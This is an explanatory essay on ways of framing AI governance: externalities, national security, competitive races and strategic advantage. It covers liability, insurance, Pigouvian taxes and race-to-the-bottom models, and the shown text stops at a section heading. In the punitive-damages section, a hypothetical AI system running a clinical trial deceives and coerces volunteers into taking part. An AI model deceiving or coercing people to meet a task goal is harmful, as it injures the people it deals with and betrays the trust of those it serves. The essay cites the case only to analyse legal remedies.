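# Framings of AI governance: externalities, national security, competition and strategic advantage

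## What does it mean to frame an AI governance problem?

The field of AI governance deals with the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy artificial intelligence. *AI Governance* (2023), a chapter from Oxford University Press, also includes the research and policy work that tries to make the technology go well. Legislators, security officials, company staff and academics take part, and they disagree about which policies to adopt, partly because they disagree about what the problem is. Some see a risky product whose makers don't pay for the damage. Others see a threat to the state, a race in which everyone cuts corners, or a contest that their own country has to win.

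Each of these is a framing (or frame), a way of describing an issue that identifies a problem, a cause, a responsible actor and a kind of remedy.

### The four parts of a frame

The four parts come from communication research, with one change. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, described framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, which promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. Entman's example is US foreign news during the cold war, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral offence and American support for the other side as the remedy. Here "responsible actor" replaces the moral judgment, because in policy work that judgment is mostly about who has to answer for the problem.

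A frame's omissions matter as much as what it includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. With this wording, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same option as one under which 400 people would die, only 22 percent chose it.

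The experiment is a cleaner case of framing than anything in AI policy because its two versions describe identical odds, so neither can be more accurate than the other. But in AI policy, someone who likens an AI model to a polluting factory and someone who likens it to a weapon are making different claims about who will get hurt and why, and one of them may be wrong.

Evidence settles fewer arguments about AI governance than one might hope. Rein and Schon (1991), in *Frame-reflective policy discourse*, studied seemingly endless policy controversies, such as those over nuclear arms and welfare. They argued that the parties construct the problem through frames that combine facts, values, theories and interests, so they also "disagree about the nature of their disagreements". Braun, summarising the pair's later work in *Between representation and narration*, describes a frame as an account of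 what is wrong and what needs fixing, which also suggests what to do. Two people can agree that a new AI model is dangerous and still argue about different problems, because one is thinking about liability law and the other about rivalry with China.

### Tools for thinking and tools of persuasion

Researchers use frames to decide what to study, while politicians, companies and campaigners use them to steer what an audience notices. The two uses are easy to confuse because the same phrase often serves both.

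Stein-Perlman (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, had the research use in mind. An analytic frame, in that account, is a conceptual orientation that makes some aspects of an issue salient, with cues about what to understand, what one's goals and role are, and what to ignore. Stein-Perlman then sets out ten frames for AI strategy, meaning research that informs efforts to make AI go well:

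- Make a plan: identify the relevant actors, what they could do, what they should do and what would move them.
- Affordances: look for useful actions that an actor would be happy to take but wouldn't think of.
- Intermediate goals: find targets more specific than "make AI go well".
- Threat modelling: build a causal account of a possible disaster and look for points to intervene.
- Theories of victory: start from futures that went well and work backwards.
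- Tactics and policy development: turn high-level goals into measures that could succeed in messy real conditions.
- Memes and frames: work out which attitudes would improve decisions if they spread.
- Exploration, world-modelling and forecasting: get clearer about the future before choosing a goal.
- Nearcasting: assume that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's, and ask what to do.
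- Leverage: work on the possible futures where effort counts most.

Most of these are methods that a researcher could apply under any account of the problem. Threat modelling works as well for a stolen model as for a careless developer. But a different account of the problem can change what a researcher uses the method to study. Stein-Perlman points out that, although strategists commonly assume AI developers have a natural incentive to race, on some views they have none, because "winning" would be bad even for the winner. A researcher who accepts this will spend less time on how to restrain a race and more on whether developers understand the risk.

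Only the "memes and frames" item, which Stein-Perlman distinguishes from the rest, concerns persuasion. "Frames" there means the lenses through which people interpret the world. The scholarly literature has a similar split. *Approaches to policy framing* (Dodge and Metze, 2024) sorts 68 policy-journal articles into five approaches, including one that studies how people make sense of an issue and another that studies how they fight over it. Braun places Entman firmly in the approach that studies conflict, as a theorist of deliberate manipulation. That is a little unfair, since Entman allows that communicators often frame without knowing it.

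Much of the framing in public talk about AI looks deliberate. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, searched US news from 2012 to 2020 for four frames: Competition, Killer Robots, World Without Work and Economic Gold Rush. Competition was the most common, with 1,702 occurrences, and PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, carried it most often. An earlier CSET analysis, *Mainframes*, found that the Americans who most often used the competition frame to motivate an audience came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. *International AI Narratives Research* (Stone, 2024), which examined 300,000 words of talk about AI in the EU, the UK and the US, found that industry speakers chose their frames on purpose and advocates of safer AI mostly didn't.

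Imbrie and colleagues found one of their four frames in only 2.6 percent of the articles that mentioned AI. But they searched for stock phrases near the term "AI", so they would have missed any article that framed the subject in other words.

A frame can also limit which options people consider, even when it doesn't settle which one they choose. Entman notes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites argued over whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first, while hardly anyone proposed negotiation. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) likewise warns that familiar narratives about AI carry assumptions about risk into policy and narrow the choice of approaches. For example, legislators who argue over how to win an arms race have already accepted that they are in one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms race frame is "not inevitable but chosen" and that scholars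 already have alternatives, such as treating AI as a normal technology.

### Past cases, and when a framing fits

A framing is useful to researchers largely because it suggests which history to study. A researcher might read about aircraft safety if they think of AI as a hazardous product, or arms control if they think of it as a weapon. Work on AI governance falls into at least nine such framings.

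| Framing | Typical AI policy work | Past cases it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Product with large negative externalities | Model evaluations as a basis for standards; whistleblower protection | Low accident rates in aviation and nuclear power |
| Innovation policy for safety | Incentives to invent safety technology | Solar subsidies and basic research on climate technology |
| National security risk | Tests for help with biological weapons; limits on open models | Controls on nuclear and chemical weapons; malware |
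| Preventing competitive dynamics | Keeping advanced chips from Chinese firms; information security at AI companies | Measures against corporate tax havens |
| Instrument of great-power conflict | Visas for highly skilled workers | Early nuclear weapons policy; early space technology |
| Consumer welfare | Standards for chatbots that give financial advice | Rules on advertising and consumer finance |
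| Political economy | Bias, election integrity, shared gains from automation | Britain's People's Budget; US civil rights laws |
| Military technology | Campaigns against autonomous weapons | Bans on especially cruel weapons |
| Innovation policy for growth | AI for drug discovery and health care | Research grants and loan programmes |

The externality framing is most useful where a single government can pass strong, competent rules and enforce them. It is less useful if security worries override the rules or if companies escape them by moving to a country with laxer ones.

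Where regulation and coordination are too hard, innovation policy can help by making the safer choice cheaper. Cheap solar panels cut emissions even in countries that ignore climate treaties. This approach helps much less when the parties are actively competing. It is hard to think of an invention, for example, that would make states give up nuclear weapons voluntarily.

Limits on military technology tend to hold only if the armies that obey them can still fight effectively. An army can do that without targeting civilians, but not if it has to use rubber bullets.

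These conditions determine whether the remedy works, not whether the diagnosis is correct. If a developer exposes strangers to harm and no government can stop it, the externality still exists, but the usual remedy has failed. A framing can therefore be right about the problem and useless as a guide to policy, or wrong about the problem and still useful.

Nuclear weapons are the most contested historical comparison for AI. Critics object that they are a narrow class of military device, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, spreads through many sectors. AI is also harder to detect, and private companies develop much of it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear precedent and argued that much of its value doesn't depend on close similarity. The precedent gives researchers concepts for describing strategic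 situations, helps them recognize approaches that won't work, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz covers, conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals would find an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead just as unfair.

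Hatz's defence of the nuclear analogy is persuasive within limits, but it makes the analogy very hard to discredit, because a mismatch also counts as a lesson. Comparing AI to nuclear technology also doesn't show which framing a person is using. Reactor safety fits the externality framing, non-proliferation fits the national security framing, and people who want their country to lead can cite the early American monopoly on the bomb.

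### The four main framings

Four framings carry most of the argument about advanced AI.

The externality framing treats AI risk as a problem of incentives. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to an action, so the actor has no reason to consider it. AI developers collect the revenue from a model, while outsiders bear part of the risk. Under this framing, developers are responsible for that risk, and the remedies are rules, liability or taxes that make them bear its cost.

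Under the competitive dynamics framing, rivalry causes the problem, because even a conscientious developer that stops to run more tests may fall behind one that doesn't. Blaming one company achieves little, so remedies have to bind all the rivals at once or make being first less rewarding.

The national security framing treats AI mainly as a source of threats to the state. Hostile governments, terrorists or criminals might steal or misuse a powerful model. Under this framing, the state and its security agencies are responsible for addressing these threats. Remedies include secrecy, government testing and export controls (legal limits on selling or transferring goods, software or knowledge abroad).

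People who adopt the strategic advantage framing care most about which country or company leads. They fear that the wrong one will take the lead, and their remedies are investment, talent and sometimes measures to slow the rival. The writer Holden Karnofsky calls this the "competition frame".

Suppose a company is about to release a model stronger than any on the market, and its own tests show that the model can find security flaws in widely used software. People with different framings would ask different questions about the same test result. Someone with the externality framing would first ask who pays if criminals use the model to hack a hospital, and whether the company bears any of that cost. Someone focused on competitive dynamics would first ask whether the company cut its testing short because a rival had a launch planned. A security official would want to know who could get hold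 of the model and whether the government can examine it before release. Someone concerned with strategic advantage would ask how far ahead the model puts the country and how soon foreign competitors could copy it.

### Three meanings of "competition"

In the AI governance literature, "competition" can mean a race that erodes safety, a contest to lead, or ordinary rivalry in a market. People who fear a race want less competition, people who want to lead want to win it, and regulators who enforce competition law usually want more of it, because rivalry between sellers keeps prices down. If the leading AI companies agreed to delay their next models together, a safety researcher might welcome the delay, while a competition lawyer might suspect the companies of forming a cartel.

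The same confusion affects the statistics. The Competition frame that Imbrie and colleagues counted covers both geopolitical and business rivalry, so its prevalence in the news is poor evidence that journalists were writing about a contest between states. CSET also describes national security as only one dimension of the rivalry between the United States and China over AI.

People who mean different things by "competition" can also support the same policy, so their support doesn't show which meaning they intend. The table above lists keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies as a way to prevent competitive dynamics, on the theory that a developer with no close rival can be careful. A supporter of strategic advantage would back the same controls to stay ahead, and might then use the lead to develop AI faster. It is clearer to call the race that erodes safety "competitive dynamics" and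 the contest to lead "strategic advantage", and to keep "competition" for markets.

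## What follows if AI risk is a cost that developers impose on others?

People who adopt the externality framing think AI developers take too many risks because other people would bear most of the harm. Even a careful developer that estimates the danger correctly can release a model that the people at risk would prefer it not release.

### Pigou and Coase

The British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou worked out the idea in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), which separates what an activity earns for its owner from what it adds to society. Sparks from a steam engine can set fire to a neighbour's woods. If the railway doesn't have to pay for the trees, it will spend less on preventing sparks than it would if it owned the woods. Pigou wanted the state to close the gap between private and social gain by taxing activities that harm outsiders and subsidising those that benefit them. Economists now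 use the term "Pigouvian tax" for a tax equal to the damage.

Ronald Coase replied in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the parties can sometimes solve the problem themselves by bargaining. In his example, a rancher's cattle trample a farmer's crops. If the law is clear about who has which rights, and bargaining costs nothing, the two will agree on the number of cattle that maximizes their combined profit, and the law will determine only who pays whom.

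Bargaining of this kind won't work for most AI risks. A developer can't negotiate with everyone whom a misused model might hurt, and most of those people don't know they are at risk. So writers who see AI risk as an externality mostly follow Pigou. But Coase also pointed out that either party may be able to prevent the harm, and this applies to AI too. If a new model can find flaws in hospital software, it may be cheaper for the software's maker to fix them than for the AI developer to withhold the model. A rule that puts the whole cost on the AI developer gives the software's maker less reason to fix them.

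### A worked example

Suppose a release has a 2 percent chance of causing $300 billion in harm. The expected harm is $6 billion, of which the developer would bear one-twelfth, through lost sales and a few lawsuits, and outsiders would bear the rest. Spending $1 billion on safety before release would cut the chance of disaster to 1 percent. This would reduce the expected harm by $3 billion, so the spending would be worthwhile for society. But the developer's own expected losses would fall by only $250 million, so it would have no financial incentive to spend the $1 billion.

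| Who pays after a disaster | Developer's loss in a disaster | Developer's expected saving from the safety work | Does it spend the $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly outsiders | $25 billion | $0.25 billion | No |
| The developer, in full | $300 billion | $3 billion | Yes |
| The developer, until its $60 billion of assets run out | $60 billion | $0.6 billion | No |

Full liability corrects the developer's incentive, but a company can't pay out more than it has. One with $60 billion in assets will treat a $300 billion disaster as a $60 billion one. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues, using the case of an AI system that kills a million people, that once the damages would bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to care whether the harm could be greater. In this example, the safety work would pay for itself only if the developer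 had more than $100 billion to lose.

The example assumes that everyone knows the odds. If the chance of disaster were 0.02 percent, halving it would save society only $30 million, so spending $1 billion to do that would be a waste.

### Safety standards and testing

A government could require the $1 billion of safety work. The developer would pay for it before release, so it couldn't escape the cost through bankruptcy. However, the regulator would have to know which precautions work and whether they are worth their price.

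In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) doubts that regulators can know enough to set the right rules. Agencies understand the most advanced models less well than the companies that train them, so some rules will be too strict and others too lax. Rules spread established precautions well, but they give companies little reason to look for better ones. This matters because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe.

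American legislators have mostly asked developers for information instead of specific precautions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, when Anthropic was circulating a draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test their models and submit to outside evaluators. The Commerce Department could ask a judge to stop a release, but only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of either damage above $1 billion or more than 50 deaths and serious injuries. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading labs has yet done damage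 on that scale. A judge might not call a 2 percent chance of $300 billion in harm "imminent", even though its expected cost is six times the bill's threshold.

### Liability and punitive damages

Weil, a law professor, would make liability the main instrument and use regulation to fill the gaps. Weil favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care. Under the more common negligence standard, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which in practice means established precautions. Strict liability therefore gives developers a reason to invent new precautions. Courts also don't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field that changes every few months.

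Some disasters would cause more damage than anyone could pay for. Weil proposes charging developers for these in advance, through punitive damages in "near-miss" cases, where a system does limited harm but could easily have done far more.

Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that catastrophe is $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, that gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

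Under this calculation, the developer bears the full risk only if every such deployment ends in a near miss and a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect, and the developer might not be able to pay that either.

American courts would also have to change how they award punitive damages. They usually require malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to let the award far exceed the actual harm. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that Weil's version may violate the constitutional right to due process and would send developers a very noisy signal about what to fix. Weil answers the legal obstacles by arguing that state courts have the power to reform the doctrine and that legislatures could do so by statute.

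A more serious weakness is that some catastrophes may come without a near miss. Developers might even learn to eliminate small, embarrassing failures while doing little about the large ones. Weil concedes this in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would tie the size of the award to how closely the small harm tracks the large risk. That is sensible, but a jury would have to estimate something that AI researchers can't yet measure.

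Political support for liability has been mixed. On October 7, 2026, a House Democrat published a draft bill that would make it easier for victims to sue AI developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*), but the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover it, or investors to put up the money instead, couldn't deploy its model. An insured developer would pay for the risk upfront through its premium, and the insurer, a more cautious company, would have a say in whether the model is deployed. The requirement has to accompany liability, because insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the costs they impose on others, as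 Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group.

However, a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance, according to Trout (2025) in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Adding that to the $60 billion of assets in the example raises the saving from the safety work to $0.8 billion, which is still less than the work costs. For larger losses, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge premiums based on risk. Such premiums would amount to a Pigouvian tax.

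Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, doesn't think developers' limited assets are the main problem. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have survived a $20 billion judgment, although many start-ups could not. Trout expects insurance to do more good by correcting founders' overconfidence and paying for safety research. Trout thinks the best arrangement would be a single specialised insurer that covers only catastrophes, ideally owned by the developers, but doesn't expect one to form unless the law requires it.

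In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) think insurers mostly won't make their clients safer. They base this on the record of insurance against cyberattacks. Most victims didn't have to report attacks, so insurers had little data, and a surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise. Insurers judged clients' security from questionnaires and set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a client that improved its defences often saved nothing. They also sent in lawyers, who sometimes preferred to keep the causes of an incident off the record. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require incident reports first.

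Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives a more favorable account of the same history, crediting nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Both accounts can be right, because insurers may be good at spreading precautions that are known to work but bad at finding out which ones do. AI safety currently needs more help identifying effective precautions than spreading them.

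Meanwhile, many insurers want to stop covering AI damage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that American state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude it from corporate policies. OpenAI reportedly has cover of about $300 million, a thousandth of the harm in the example. CSIS, which mainly wants businesses to keep adopting AI, proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the liability of nuclear power companies and made them buy insurance up to the limit. Weil, who wants AI developers to be careful, rejects that model because it would relieve them of the extreme risks that they most need to worry about.

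### Taxes and the pace of adoption

A Pigouvian tax requires a measurable quantity to tax. Governments can tax carbon dioxide because every ton does about the same damage, wherever it comes from, even though no one can trace a flood to one power station. Weil points out that nobody can say how much risk a given step in AI development adds, whereas a court can often trace a particular harm to a particular system.

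The economist Charles Jones has raised the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spending the revenue on safety research. Chips are easy to count, but the developer in the example would owe the same tax whether or not it did the safety work. The tax would therefore discourage large models in general without rewarding safety work.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study taxes on the businesses that use AI. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, it does damage in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors can't switch back. The damage is greater when the technology is better.

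Waiting lets society learn how likely a disaster is. In the paper's illustration, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20 percent, and a disaster that is coming arrives after 20 years on average. Twenty years without one would lower the probability to about 8 percent. The illustration also assumes that half the sectors using the new technology could not switch back when disaster strikes, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. A planner who wanted to maximise total welfare would introduce the technology in the least dangerous sectors first and speed up adoption later. Full adoption would take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

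A better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. Faster growth increases the damage that a disaster would do, and it puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of them. The result reverses when the potential damage is smaller than the technology's output.

Private companies adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order: a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great harm to democracy. The tax that corrects a given sector is

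tax = μλη × (δ − γ)Q / (ρ − g)

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector would be stuck. The damage to society is δ and the part the company bears is γ, both measured relative to the technology's quality, Q. Dividing by ρ − g, the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate, converts a stream of future damage into a present value.

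A single tax rate for all sectors can delay adoption but can't change which sectors adopt first. To change that order, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe, while leaving the other sectors free to choose. Insurers' withdrawal from AI coverage looks like a crude version of the single rate, since broad exclusions discourage harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

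The 40- and 60-year figures depend on the numbers chosen for the model, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about them. The model also requires the technology's growth rate to stay below the discount rate, here 4 percent, so it can't represent the explosive growth that some people expect from AI. It assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors adopt the technology. If people discover AI's dangers by using it, some early experiments are worth the risk. Because the model concerns businesses that use AI, it offers little guidance on a system that escapes from its developer's computers.

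### Safety research as an under-supplied good

Safety research, by contrast, has a positive externality. Once a developer finds a way to make models safer, others can use the idea without depleting it, and it is hard to keep secret. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) therefore treats safety research as a public good, which markets tend to under-supply.

Liability alone doesn't give developers enough incentive to fund safety research that benefits them all. Suppose a $5 billion research project would save each of five developers $3 billion in expected damages. Together they would save $15 billion, but none would fund the project alone, even if each were fully liable for its own harms. They could negotiate a Coasean agreement to share the cost, but each would be tempted to let the other four pay. Weil suggests prizes, subsidies and government research. These will work only if someone can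 tell which safety research is useful.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how large the budget should be. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones assumes that AI poses a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, the best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, even if nobody cares about future generations.

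Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. The exact percentages are unreliable because no one has measured how much safety a dollar buys. The more robust finding is that people alive today have a strong selfish interest in even a fairly small reduction in risk, provided that money can buy it. Jones told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

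### Harms that nobody can price

All these remedies need some estimate of the risk, and for the worst outcomes, even the value of avoiding them is disputed. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates the largest one-time risk of human extinction that a planner should accept from AI that would raise economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. The answer depends mainly on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

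| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When risk aversion is 2 or more, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. But if AI halved the death rate and life expectancy doubled to 200 years, the planner would accept an extinction risk of more than one in four, because years of life gained and years lost to extinction are in the same units.

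In a simpler version of the model, AI brings 10 percent growth with a continuing risk of extinction. At the lowest risk aversion that Jones considers there, the planner should run AI for 40 years if the risk is 1 percent a year, despite a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period, but should shut it down immediately if the risk is 2 percent a year. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

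Jones's planner counts everyone's gains and losses, so the results address how much risk is worth taking but don't settle who should pay for it. They also imply that the risk has no single price, because poor people gain more from extra consumption and so should be more willing to gamble than rich people. Setting a tax or a damages award therefore requires choosing whose valuation to use.

Weil replies that every policy on AI risk involves an estimate, even if nobody writes it down, and that a jury at least sees how a system failed before deciding. That is fair, but some policies can work with a much rougher estimate than others. In the worked example, the $1 billion of safety work is worthwhile if the initial chance of disaster exceeds about 0.7 percent. A regulator who is sure the chance is above that threshold can require the work without knowing whether it is 2 percent or 5 percent. Setting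 a tax or a punitive award requires the figure itself. When the risk is very uncertain but a cheap precaution exists, this favours safety standards over Weil's preferred remedy.

### Customers, foreigners and governments

The framing fits harm to a developer's own customers less well. A customer can refuse the deal, and a company that sells dangerous products tends to lose business. For this reason, Trout sees much less for insurers to correct when accidents harm customers than when catastrophes harm outsiders. But customers often can't judge how safe an AI model is. CSIS also notes that AI companies' contracts limit their liability and pass the remaining risk to the businesses that use their models, and from there to consumers. Parents have sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, who took his own life after long conversations with ChatGPT. Strict liability could cover such cases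 too, but consumer protection law deals more directly with the underlying problem, the limits on what buyers know and can bargain for.

Harm also crosses borders. If one country imposes strict liability, developers can move to another. Victims can still sue a foreign developer, but they may have trouble collecting if it has few assets in their country. Weil proposes that governments, above all those of the United States and China, agree by treaty to enforce each other's judgments, but admits that this may not be feasible. A government may not even want to prevent spillovers that weaken its rivals, which Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe call "rivalrous externalities".

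All of this assumes that the state can and will make developers pay. California's 2025 law on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, caps the state's penalty at $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. For the developer in the example, a 2 percent chance of that penalty is an expected cost of $20,000. Schwarcz and Wolff defend the law on the grounds that its reporting rules will produce data that insurers and regulators lack, which is a reasonable argument for treating it as a first step.

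Governments are even less likely to hold themselves to account. Liability would lose most of its effect if a state took over the leading AI companies, because many governments are immune from lawsuits and officials respond more to political pressure than to damages. Weil points out that most other forms of regulation would also lose most of their effect.

Liability does not reach every developer that contributes to a harm. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts people. No court would hold Meta responsible, even though its decision made the harm more likely. For harms caused by the pressure that developers put on one another, Weil would use other tools, such as direct regulation of open models, international coordination and exemptions from competition law.

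## Does competition make AI developers less careful?

Even a developer that would itself suffer all the harm from a disaster may take dangerous risks if it has rivals, because slowing down could let a less careful company win the race and cause the disaster anyway. People who adopt the competitive dynamics framing worry most about this pressure.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 therefore exposes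 everyone to a 20 percent risk of disaster, however careful the losers were.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, which ranges from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by dropping just below 0.2. That would give it almost a 20 percent chance of success, which is better than the zero it gets if the leader wins. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.3. The second team then gains nothing by undercutting it, because it could win only by abandoning safety completely, which would make disaster certain. With the leader's safety at 0.3,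 the risk of disaster is 70 percent.

At enmity 0.5, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.6. The second team could still win by dropping to 0.3, which would give it a 30 percent chance of a payoff of 1. But if it lets the leader win, it has a 60 percent chance of a payoff of 0.5, which is just as good. The risk falls to 40 percent. In general,

leader's safety level = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With the same enmity and a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader would take every precaution.

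### Why more rivals, hostility and information raise the risk

In the full model, each team draws its capability at random between zero and some maximum. The table shows the average risk of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when the maximum is 2. A team can gain at most one point by giving up all its precautions, so capability matters quite a lot at this setting.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
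|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

Enmity raises the risk because it makes losing worse. Adding teams also raises it. When capabilities are public, the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams competing alone, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. When no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, each of five teams expects to win only a fifth of the time. Each then has less reason to be careful, because its own safety level matters only if it wins.

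More surprisingly, information about rivals can give a team more reason to cut safety. Without it, a team can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result, and usually it wouldn't. But a leader that can see a rival just behind it knows that cutting safety would change the result.

These patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the biggest risks. Adding teams then makes the race safer if capability matters enough, because a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

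### What later models change

The 2013 model gives victory to the team with the highest score, however small the margin. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) let the outcome depend partly on luck. Races in which a small lead nearly guarantees victory are usually more dangerous. In other races, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private, because rivals compete less hard when they learn that they are far apart. So the warning about information applies mainly to races that the leader is almost sure to win. A team can also overestimate its competitor, which leads it to invest too much in speed.

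Competitors who fall behind might also take more risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled states that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In their model, the state that is behind waits until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. A capable state facing a bitter enemy has less reason to wait. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people's behaviour in a two-player game. Unsafe moves earned players more immediately and advanced them faster, but raised their own chance of a setback after winning or tying. Players who fell behind were more inclined to make unsafe moves. A game is weak evidence about companies with boards and lawyers, but it suggests a large lead may be less safe than the 2013 model implies if the team behind responds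 by taking more risks.

The most important change is to let rivals react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would end both companies' profits. Both companies race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader pauses until safety research catches up, without any government telling it to. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

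Rivalry therefore doesn't always produce a race. But these companies care only about their own profits, so they may race even when the danger is tolerable for them but terrible for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the companies took some of society's losses into account, as liability is supposed to make them do.

Their model also reverses the advice about secrecy. A company that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking a truce more tempting. In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to what others do, so knowing about each other's progress can only tempt them to be less careful. When companies can respond, they need to see each other's progress to keep a truce. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a related problem: when monitoring is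 poor and the danger is high, each company would stop if the other did, so they can end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give way.

### Rivalry or externality?

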